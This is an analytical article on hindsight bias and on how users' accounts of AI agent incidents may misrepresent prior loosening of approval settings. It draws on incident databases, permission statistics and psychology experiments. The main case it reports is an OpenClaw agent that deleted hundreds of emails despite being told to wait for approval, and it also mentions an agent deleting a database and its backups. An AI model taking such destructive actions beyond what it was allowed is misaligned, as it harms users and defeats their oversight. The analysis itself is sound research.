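# Hindsight bias and the weakness of self-reported accounts of AI agent incidents

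## What prior loosening is, and why incident stories are used to find it

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge or remember it as more foreseeable than it was. It is an old problem in the study of accidents. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks on someone's files or accounts. Hindsight bias now also matters when these agents fail, because the public usually hears about the failure from someone who already knows how it ended.

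Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, gave one such account on 23 February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. She called this a rookie mistake and said she "got overconfident" because the same workflow had been working on a small test inbox for weeks. Her account raises the question of whether she had relaxed her oversight step by step over those weeks or the deletion has some other history. The same question comes up whenever an agent fails after a long run without trouble, and the answer determines what needs fixing.

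### Agents, approvals and transcripts

A chatbot returns text, while an agent also takes actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools, changing things outside the conversation and adapting to the results. A tool here is anything the model can operate by writing a command, such as a mail client, a database or a file editor. The agent chooses many of the steps itself, and its user may see them only afterwards.

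Users control those steps through permissions, the settings that determine what the agent may do and when it has to ask. For example, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the Manual mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, shows an approval prompt and waits for the user's consent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Users who tire of these prompts can add an allow rule, which lets a particular command run without a prompt from then on. They can also switch to acceptEdits mode, which allows file edits and common commands for moving and deleting files in the working directory, or to bypassPermissions mode, which removes nearly all the prompts. These are all forms of auto-approve, meaning that the agent's actions run without the user confirming each one.

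In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, checks actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March, when the default settings still asked for approval of every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default.

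A transcript is the record of one run. Anthropic includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it, and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Because a transcript covers only its own run, if the user switched off confirmations three weeks earlier, that change is more likely to be recorded in a settings file than in the transcript of the run that went wrong.

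Prior loosening is a datable relaxation of approval, permissions, review or the separation of systems that someone made before an incident and that did no harm at first. The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes a general feeling of having grown careless, which can't be dated, and any change that causes damage the first time the agent runs under it.

### Where the drift account comes from

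The idea that people lower their guard in small steps long predates AI agents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how judgment at NASA gradually worsened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She worked from documents and archival data, as she explained in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. NASA had known for years that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding in flight. Each time, engineers looked for the cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

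Vaughan returned to it after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of foam debris seventeen years later. Foam had been striking shuttles for years too. Her *System Effects* explains why the engineers did not read the damage as a warning. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded they had solved the problem. Other signals were weak, arising in circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others came so often that the engineers took them as proof that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw was harmless. Project groups then passed their risk assessments up the hierarchy, where they became the basis for further assessments.

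People who borrow the phrase tend to leave out two features of this history. NASA's staff saw damage on flight after flight and had to keep explaining it. They were also following the rules, and knowing this gave them some of their confidence, even as their idea of acceptable damage changed.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker described the pattern more generally. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013), a chapter that draws on his 2011 book, describes organisations that decline slowly because they "take past results as a guarantee for continued success". It lists five features that together may characterise drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that is hard to control, and a protective structure (boards, regulators, procedures) that contributes to the decline. The mechanism that applies best to AI agents is what Dekker calls a feedback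 imbalance. Managers can easily find out how much time or money a decision saved, but it is much harder for them to find out how much safety they gave up in return. Someone who turns off approval prompts has the same problem, because the time saved is obvious the same day and the added risk may not show for months, if it ever does. Dekker also observes that such a decline is "easy to see and depict in retrospect", which is one reason critics say that a determined reader can find drift behind any accident.

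In December 2025 the idea was applied to AI agents. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes at length from an essay of the same title by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe although the models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted instructions in the material a model reads (prompt injection). Because nothing bad happens most of the time, vendors and organisations lower their guard or skip human oversight altogether, reasoning that "it worked last time". He says they take the absence of a successful attack so far as proof that their defences are sound.

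This idea is looser than Vaughan's. Willison, a software developer, describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied followed their protocols. NASA could also inspect eroded O-rings after a successful flight, while an agent's user often has only a task that came out fine. Rehberger's claim about the habits of an industry may still be right, but applying it to one person's deleted inbox requires evidence about that person.

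### What the account predicts

The drift account, as the term is used from here on, explains a failure as the end of many small relaxations, each of which earlier success had made seem acceptable. Applied to an agent that fails after long trouble-free use, it commits whoever proposes it to something fairly specific:

- there were several relaxations, and they can be put in order;
- a stretch of success followed each of them;
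- each success made the next relaxation easier to accept.

Suppose a developer starts in Manual mode. After two quiet weeks she clicks "don't ask again" for the command that runs her tests. A month later she adds an allow rule for Python, which is a bigger step than it looks because a Python script can do nearly anything a shell command can. Then she stops reading the agent's changes before accepting them. Finally she gives it the password to the live database, and some weeks later it deletes a table. This is drift if the good weeks persuaded her to give the agent more freedom. If she would have handed over the password on the first day, drift is the wrong explanation, even though the dates are the same. The causal claim therefore depends on the last prediction, and a list of dates alone cannot establish it.

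There is decent evidence that users loosen their settings over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users of Claude Code let it run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. In the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but cautions that some users may have been setting the product up the way they liked it, because the default asked for approval of every action. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who leave early. Later figures also suggest loosening. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage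 points every five weeks.

These numbers make drift reasonable to suspect, but they are weak evidence of it in any given case, since most of those users presumably never lost a database.

### Other histories with the same ending

An original weakness is a gap in protection that existed from the start and that nobody closed. Approval prompts may be an example. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The prompts were therefore a poor barrier from the start, and fading attention, which resembles drift on a small scale, made them somewhat worse. The fading involved no change in settings that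 an investigator could date. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the prompts with its classifier.

In a sudden change, the setup was adequate for the old conditions, but then a new model, task or credential was introduced. Yue's own explanation describes a sudden change. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she writes that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. By her account, her instruction to wait was lost in the process. If she is right, the weeks on the test inbox could not have warned her, because that inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction.

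Vendors can also cause a sudden change. In early August, Claude Code users on the affected plans who had never changed a setting were approving actions themselves. Later that month, a classifier was approving actions for them. Whether that counts as a loosening is debatable. It removed human approval, but in Anthropic's tests the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved.

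A long quiet period before an accident can also arise by chance, under constant risk and with nobody relaxing any precautions. The classifier missed the other 11% of dangerous commands. If that rate were constant and each miss were independent, it would stop six dangerous commands in a row about half the time (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50), and the user would see no failures until one got through. If an agent had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm in any session, the probability that its first 200 sessions would pass without incident would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Vaughan's case against chance at NASA also rested on the history of decisions about the same flaw and, later, on a second accident with nearly the same organisational causes.

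The histories can also overlap, and Yue's incident has elements of several. She moved the agent from a test inbox to a real one after weeks of success. That looks like one relaxation in the separation of systems, but the drift account needs several, and the harm seems to have followed as soon as she made this one. She also reports moving in the opposite direction before the deletion, by removing every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's instruction files. Her only known safeguard against deletion was a sentence in the chat, so one could equally call the case an original weakness that the larger inbox exposed. She said she had not fully worked it out.

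### Three kinds of testimony and two ways to be wrong

The full transcript and the history of settings would make these cases much easier to sort out, but outsiders seldom have either. They rely instead on incident narratives, which are accounts written after the event. These come from three kinds of source. Users write posts, as Yue did. Vendors issue statements. When Anthropic announced its new default, it described three harmful actions that its classifier had stopped inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units. Agents produce confessions, in which they admit fault and give reasons when asked about a harmful act. In its reply to Yue, OpenClaw admitted that it had violated her instructions, announced a new "hard rule" about getting approval first, and assured her that it would not happen again.

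People then retell these accounts, and the retelling can settle a question that the original left open. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the agent as doing well enough on the test inbox "to earn her trust", so that she ran it on her real one, and then gives the compaction explanation. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the intergovernmental organisation's incident database, describes a malfunction in which the agent ignored her commands. Both accounts go back to the same few posts, but someone looking for drift would quote Slashdot, while someone looking for a software fault would quote the OECD.

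Readers of such material may take a remark about overconfidence as evidence of a gradual loosening that never happened. They may also miss a real loosening because the account describes a bug and nobody asks what the user had changed beforehand. These mistakes lead to different repairs. If compaction caused Yue's incident but people attribute it to drift, they will tell users to stay vigilant, and the next long session will lose another instruction in the same way. If trust in the agent caused it but people blame compaction, developers will fix compaction, and users will go on moving agents from test accounts to real ones after a few good weeks.

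## Which incidents get told, and what is missing from the record

The public knows about Yue's inbox because she posted about it. Other people whose agents delete something may restore a backup and tell nobody, perhaps partly because they had been supervising the agent loosely. Claiming that loosened supervision tends to precede agent failures requires knowing which failures become public and how common loosened supervision is in the deployments nobody hears about.

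### Six filters between an event and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The list is meant for all kinds of AI systems. With agents, each filter removes information that matters to the drift account.

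An event passes the detection filter if it causes harm that somebody can notice. Near misses usually don't pass, such as when an agent proposes to delete a directory and the user happens to read the prompt and refuses. Loosening safeguards never passes if it doesn't lead to harm. A developer who has run an agent without approval prompts for a year and lost nothing appears in no incident database, yet investigators would need her case to compare with that of the developer who lost a database table.

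Attribution means recognising the harm as an AI failure. Agents often work through their users' own accounts, so the damage can look like the user's mistake or a colleague's. Someone who finds a database table missing on Monday may well blame a script that ran on Friday rather than the agent.

Next, somebody has to record the incident, and the record has to survive. Incidents that are quietly repaired drop out at this stage. If the developer restores the table from a backup in ten minutes, he has little reason to write anything down. If he also tightens a setting, he may overwrite the only record of its previous value.

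The law compels very little reporting, so disclosure depends on whether someone who has the record wants to report it. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found rules on reporting AI incidents only in the EU, California and New York. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it does not assign any authority to compile or publish the reports. California's law, like New York's from 2027, requires a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, but it does not require public disclosure. A programmer whose agent wipes a database table would not normally have to tell anyone.

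The fifth filter, capture, favours incidents the press has already covered, and those with little coverage may be missed entirely. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, most of them news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of the contributors who corresponded with the database had come across an article and passed it on. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of news stories from a commercial platform and uses language models to sort them. It processes the stories in a rolling four-day window, so an incident that the press returns to weeks later can be entered again as a new one.

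The last filter is scope. Both databases accept near misses in principle. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events, and the OECD's monitor has a separate category for hazards, with 5,312 entries alongside its 9,218 incidents. An agent running without any approval prompts is arguably a hazard too, but newspapers don't cover one person's settings file, so such cases rarely come up for inclusion.

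The biases at these six filters multiply. With invented numbers, if one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance, about 26% of the first kind reach the database (0.8⁶) and under 2% of the second (0.5⁶), a seventeenfold difference. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to get through are acute, dramatic, novel and plainly caused by AI, with an English-speaking victim who has resources and speaks up. The deletion of a Meta safety director's inbox had nearly all of these features.

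### Two collections of agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues incidents involving AI agents specifically. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needed a retrievable source page and a word-for-word quotation from it, and the team set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked all of them but could see the first person's choices, so the registry has no measure of agreement between independent readers. The team discloses a conflict of interest because its employer sells security products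 for agents.

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. In 81 of these, or 24%, a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. Most of the rest are demonstrations, such as a researcher showing that a malicious email could make an assistant leak data. The 24% therefore reflects what people publish, and it changes when a source is removed. The largest source is Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger's blog. None of its 75 records involved real harm, so removing them raises the share to 31%. Removing each of the ten largest sources in turn gives shares between 23% and 31%, and removing all ten at once gives 40%.

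The registry also gives a rough indication of how many near misses go unrecorded. Of its 92 safety failures, meaning events that no attacker set off, 87 caused real harm and five did not. It seems unlikely that agents nearly cause harm so much less often than they cause it, given that Anthropic alone described three harmful actions that its classifier had stopped inside the company. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that people seldom report controls that worked.

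The share of records with real harm is 8% each for assistants and agents that needed approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures may not mean that removing approval makes harm several times more likely, though they appear to support the drift account directly. The table below regroups the counts that Kumar and colleagues publish into field events and other records. Field events are safety failures and attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use. The other records are demonstrations and vulnerabilities that researchers reported responsibly.

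| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Real harm | Field events as share of records | Real harm among field events | Real harm among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with real harm closely follows the share that are field events, because field events nearly always involve harm and demonstrations hardly ever do, whatever the level of autonomy. The rows differ mainly in their mix of the two. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix, using all 487 records, the shares with real harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They do not offer this as a correction, partly because the approval-gated row contains only two field events.

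Fully autonomous agents may still do more damage than other types. If they did, more of their records would come from the field, and equalising the mix would hide the effect. But the same table would appear if researchers preferred to probe the assistants and copilots of large vendors. The registry can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't record how many agents of each type were running.

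The dataset has even less information about the history of a deployment. The autonomy label describes the most independent action the agent took during the event, so a user who switched on full auto-approve on the first day gets the same label as one who moved to it gradually over six months. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't indicate whether any control held or failed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

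In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assembled a second collection from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two databases that draw mainly on press reports. From 3,754 records, they kept 695 incidents and sorted them into 12 types of failure between people and agents. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where the user takes part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead. They warn that these counts describe the reported record, and they draw no conclusion from differences in size. Treating the counts as rates would suggest that closely supervised systems fail almost twice as often, the opposite of the impression from the registry. The impressions differ because the two collections include different kinds of systems. Wang and colleagues define agents broadly, so their low-autonomy cases include chatbots and voice assistants with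 enormous numbers of users.

Wang and colleagues' method also gives some idea of how much such collections miss. Among 30 distinct incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both databases. When the researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents that were already in the databases. They also excluded 52 candidates because the agent had caused no failure or harm. That rule is sensible for studying failures, but it again removes near misses.

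One of Wang and colleagues' 12 types, overextension of delegated authority, sounds very much like prior loosening. They define it as permissions that gradually extend beyond their original purpose. But their example at high autonomy is an Amazon agent that inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which could have happened in a single step. The press reports behind the collection seldom give enough detail for anything more precise. Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy because reports rarely document approval requirements consistently enough for a finer division.

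### Why a set of failures cannot show that loosening causes failure

Even if every record in both collections included a complete history of settings, and most of those histories showed a loosening, the records alone could not show whether loosening contributes to failure. That would require a comparison with deployments that never failed. If loosening were rarer among those deployments, it would be a plausible cause of failure. If it were equally common, its frequency among the failures would give no reason to suspect it. If it were more common, loosening would be associated with fewer failures.

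The record lacks the base rate, which is how common a feature is among all comparable deployments, including those in which nothing went wrong. Collecting more reports does not supply it. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's long-standing warning that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on people's readiness to report and the number of systems in use, as well as the rate of harm per use, so the count can rise while the rate falls. They tried to separate these factors for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In the OECD's monitor, entries that matched their question rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three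 for 2025. They then used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of web traffic to estimate that such conversations grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful response grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these estimates, the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%, while matching entries in the database grew almost tenfold. The estimates are rough because they assume that ChatGPT's rates hold for every chatbot, and the team's own model gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell.

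### How common loosening is

The best published base rates for agents come from vendors, who can see ordinary sessions as well as failed ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users run about 20% of Claude Code sessions with full auto-approve, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. An investigator who finds full auto-approve in a failed session would therefore often find it in experienced users' ordinary sessions too.

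It is less clear whether the rise represents looser oversight, because interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each action in advance and rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. The Decoder instead reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both interpretations fit the figures, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

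Interruption may not make up for approval. Approval happens before a command runs, but an interruption can come too late. It would have in a case Wang and colleagues list, where an agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%), and preventing damage is not among the common reasons listed. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would require more human input even if nobody were watching more closely.

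Anthropic's newer study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports no new auto-approve rate, but it finds that the agent takes about 5 actions after each message when the user seems to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seems to be an expert. If these figures also held for new and experienced users, interruptions would fall from about 1 per 100 actions (5% of turns with 5 actions each) to about 0.75 (9% of turns with 12 actions each). This calculation is rough because expertise at a task is different from time spent with the product, but it shows that users can interrupt a larger share of turns while supervising each action less.

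Neither study shows that individual people changed. The curve in the February study combines all users active at each level of experience, and it includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the product several times a day. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Of 100 new users, 20 auto-approve everything from the first day and 80 never do. All 20 stay, but 50 of the other 80 give up. The share who auto-approve everything is now 20 out of 50, so it has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting. The published curve probably reflects both real changes and this kind of selection, but it isn't enough to work out the proportions. Anthropic can link a user's sessions in Claude Code, so it should be able to find out.

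Anthropic published more recent usage figures in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the new default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. About 62% of users had either run the agent in bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Given the approval rate, turning off the prompts removes a check that was changing the outcome about 3% of the time. Those few refusals may be the ones that mattered, but users lose less protection than the change in the settings file suggests.

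Few figures are available from other vendors, and they measure different things. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reports that in about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode, the software stops at least once to consult the user. Anthropic instead counts how often the user interrupts the software. The change of default also makes it harder to continue Anthropic's older figures, because a session without manual approval no longer implies that the user chose to work that way.

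### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 40% of all agent deployments and 60% of published incidents have a history of loosening. The odds of loosening are then 60 to 40, or 1.5, among the incidents and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, among the deployments, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A deployment with loosening therefore appears 2.25 times as likely as one without it to end in a published incident.

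Now suppose that incidents with loosening are published twice as often, at a rate of one in five rather than one in ten, perhaps because "I trusted it and then it wiped my files" makes a better post than an unexplained bug. If 600 of 1,000 published incidents involve loosening, the real totals are 3,000 with loosening and 4,000 without. The true share with loosening is then about 43%, and the odds ratio falls to 0.75 / 0.67, or 1.125, so almost all of the effect came from which incidents people chose to publish.

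Embarrassment could instead make incidents with loosening less likely to be published. Someone who had switched off every safeguard may prefer to say nothing, as may an employee who was breaking company rules. If only one in ten incidents with loosening gets published, against one in five of the others, the real totals are 6,000 with loosening and 2,000 without. The true share is then 75% and the odds ratio is 4.5, so the published record understates the effect by half.

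In general, the true odds ratio is the published one divided by the relative chance of publication. At a relative chance of 2.25 the association disappears, and above that it reverses. Neither collection of incidents has the data needed to estimate the relative chance, since both draw only on incidents that somebody disclosed.

Embarrassment can also lead people to report an incident but omit that they had relaxed their settings. If one in four people who had relaxed their settings leave this out of an otherwise honest post, then relaxed settings are mentioned in 60% of published incidents but were present in 80%. With no other bias, the odds ratio would then be 6.

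The base rate is just as open to dispute, because it depends on what counts as loosening. Suppose again that 60% of incidents show it. Compared with the 62% of Anthropic's users who had at some point bypassed permissions or silenced the prompts for shell commands, the odds ratio is 0.92, which suggests no added risk. Compared with the 25% of sessions that start in bypassPermissions mode, it is 4.5. Someone arguing from incident reports could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing the comparison group. The 62% is a share of users and the 25% is a share of sessions, and neither shows when a user relaxed anything or whether a quiet period followed.

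Even a correct odds ratio would not show whether relaxed settings cause incidents. People who relax their settings may also use agents more, give them longer tasks and let them work near live systems. If permissions were identical and each action carried the same small risk, an expert's message that sets off 12 actions would be about 2.4 times as likely to end in damage as a novice's that sets off 5. A fair comparison of settings would have to match deployments by the amount and kind of work the agents did.

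## How knowing the outcome changes memory and judgement

Even with a fair comparison group, someone has to say whether the settings were loosened before each incident. If no dated record of the settings survives, that person is usually the user, recalling events after the damage. The user already knows the outcome, and experiments since the 1970s show that this knowledge can change both what people remember and how they judge it.

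### The three parts of hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, divides the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier estimate ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that things could not have gone otherwise. Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have seen the outcome coming.

Suppose a developer turned off an agent's approval prompts in March, when she thought there was a 5% chance of serious damage that spring, and lost a database table in May. She may then recall having thought the chance was 20%. She may also feel that an agent without prompts was bound to delete something eventually, or that she had known enough in March to prevent the loss. An investigator can check only her memory of the estimate, and only if she wrote it down in March.

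A person can show one level of hindsight bias without the others, although Roese and Vohs call the evidence for this sparse. In their model, memory distortion arises mainly because new information activates memories that fit it. A sense of inevitability comes from finding a causal explanation, and a sense of foreseeability depends more on people's motives and on how easily an explanation comes to mind. The developer could therefore believe that the software was certain to fail but deny that she could have known it would.

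### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, and each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage.

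Among the English-speaking students, those who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Estimates for the other endings rose in the same way, from 21% to 38% for a Gurkha victory, from 32% to 48% for a stalemate without a peace settlement, and from 12% to 27% for a stalemate with one. The four higher estimates add up to 171%, although they are for mutually exclusive endings of the same war. Fischhoff ran six such comparisons, using four different events. In all 24 cases, people who had read an ending rated it as more probable than people who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

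The students also rated how relevant each detail in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking group, the detail that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. This change in which details seem relevant may matter more for agent incidents than the shift in probability. A developer who adds an allow rule in March may make dozens of other small changes that month. After a deletion, the rule may stand out, and she may come to remember that she stopped being careful in March.

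Fischhoff then tested whether people can ignore an ending they know. He told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it, so the instruction made little difference. He asked another 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not seen an ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

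Readers of an incident post have much the same task as those 94 students. They judge what Yue should have expected when she connected the agent to her real inbox, already knowing what it did there. Written accounts can also spread the bias. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, which reach very large audiences.

Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory directly in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; published as a journal article in 1975). Before each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao. They did not know that they would later have to recall their estimates. When asked to do so about two weeks after predicting, 67% tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. When the gap was three to six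 months, 84% did.

The groups were small, some students appear in the figures for both visits, and the difference between 67% and 84% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference still suggests that memory of an estimate gets less reliable over a period about as long as many uneventful runs with an agent. The bias was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened, with only 57% shifting their remembered estimates downwards.

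### How large the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the answers are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference.

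Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reached a similar figure in an earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*. They reported a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are equal in size. They called the effect small and estimated that it might change the decisions of 7% to 27% of people in the conditions where it mattered most, and of nobody in other conditions.

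Agent incidents may produce less hindsight bias than the average experiment. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished, so the average effect may also be somewhat too high if journals preferred positive results.

Replications of Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. The catalogue kept by FORRT, an open-science project, lists three under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found no convincing effect, but both added a measure of depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent of each other. The large successful replication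 and the meta-analyses make it likely that the bias is real, but an effect of this size does not justify dismissing a user's regret as hindsight. She may have had good reasons to worry in March and may remember them correctly.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988, means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. It doesn't require a memory error. The developer may correctly recall that she thought the risk was 5% and accepted it because she kept backups. If she calls the decision reckless only because the backups turned out to be corrupt, she is showing outcome bias.

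The clearest evidence that knowing the outcome changes professionals' judgement comes from medicine. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary increased the share by 28 points. The ratings differed significantly between the two versions in 15 of the 21 cases.

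These reviewers knew the work well, but they still judged the same care differently depending on the outcome. The study doesn't show why. Some may have thought the danger had been obvious, which would be hindsight bias, while others may have thought it no more obvious but held the doctor to a harsher standard.

The same thing could happen with an agent's settings. A user who lets an agent delete data without confirmation may call that setting a sensible convenience if the agent deletes a folder of temporary files, but negligence if it deletes a customer database. Sorting incidents by whether the user "had become careless" could then partly sort them by the amount of damage. The narrow definition of prior loosening avoids some of this problem, because a settings change has the same date and content however serious the result.

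### When an outcome should change a judgement

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence. Someone who learns that a database was deleted should take that into account when judging how likely the deletion was. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the estimated chance of drawing blue next is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, that estimate should rise. If every mix was equally likely at the start, it rises to four in seven, or about 57%.

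The justified change can be much larger with an agent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that her agent's monthly risk of destroying something is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her overall estimate is 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). Then the agent deletes a table. The probability that the true figure is 20% rises from 10% to about 69% (0.02 / 0.029), and her estimate for the next month rises to about 14%. She is right to conclude that the setup was more dangerous than she had thought, but she would be wrong to say that she had thought it dangerous before the deletion, because her estimate then was 2.9%.

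Roese and Vohs likewise argue that people should use what they know about an outcome when making decisions about the present and future, but that using it to judge what someone could have known earlier causes errors.

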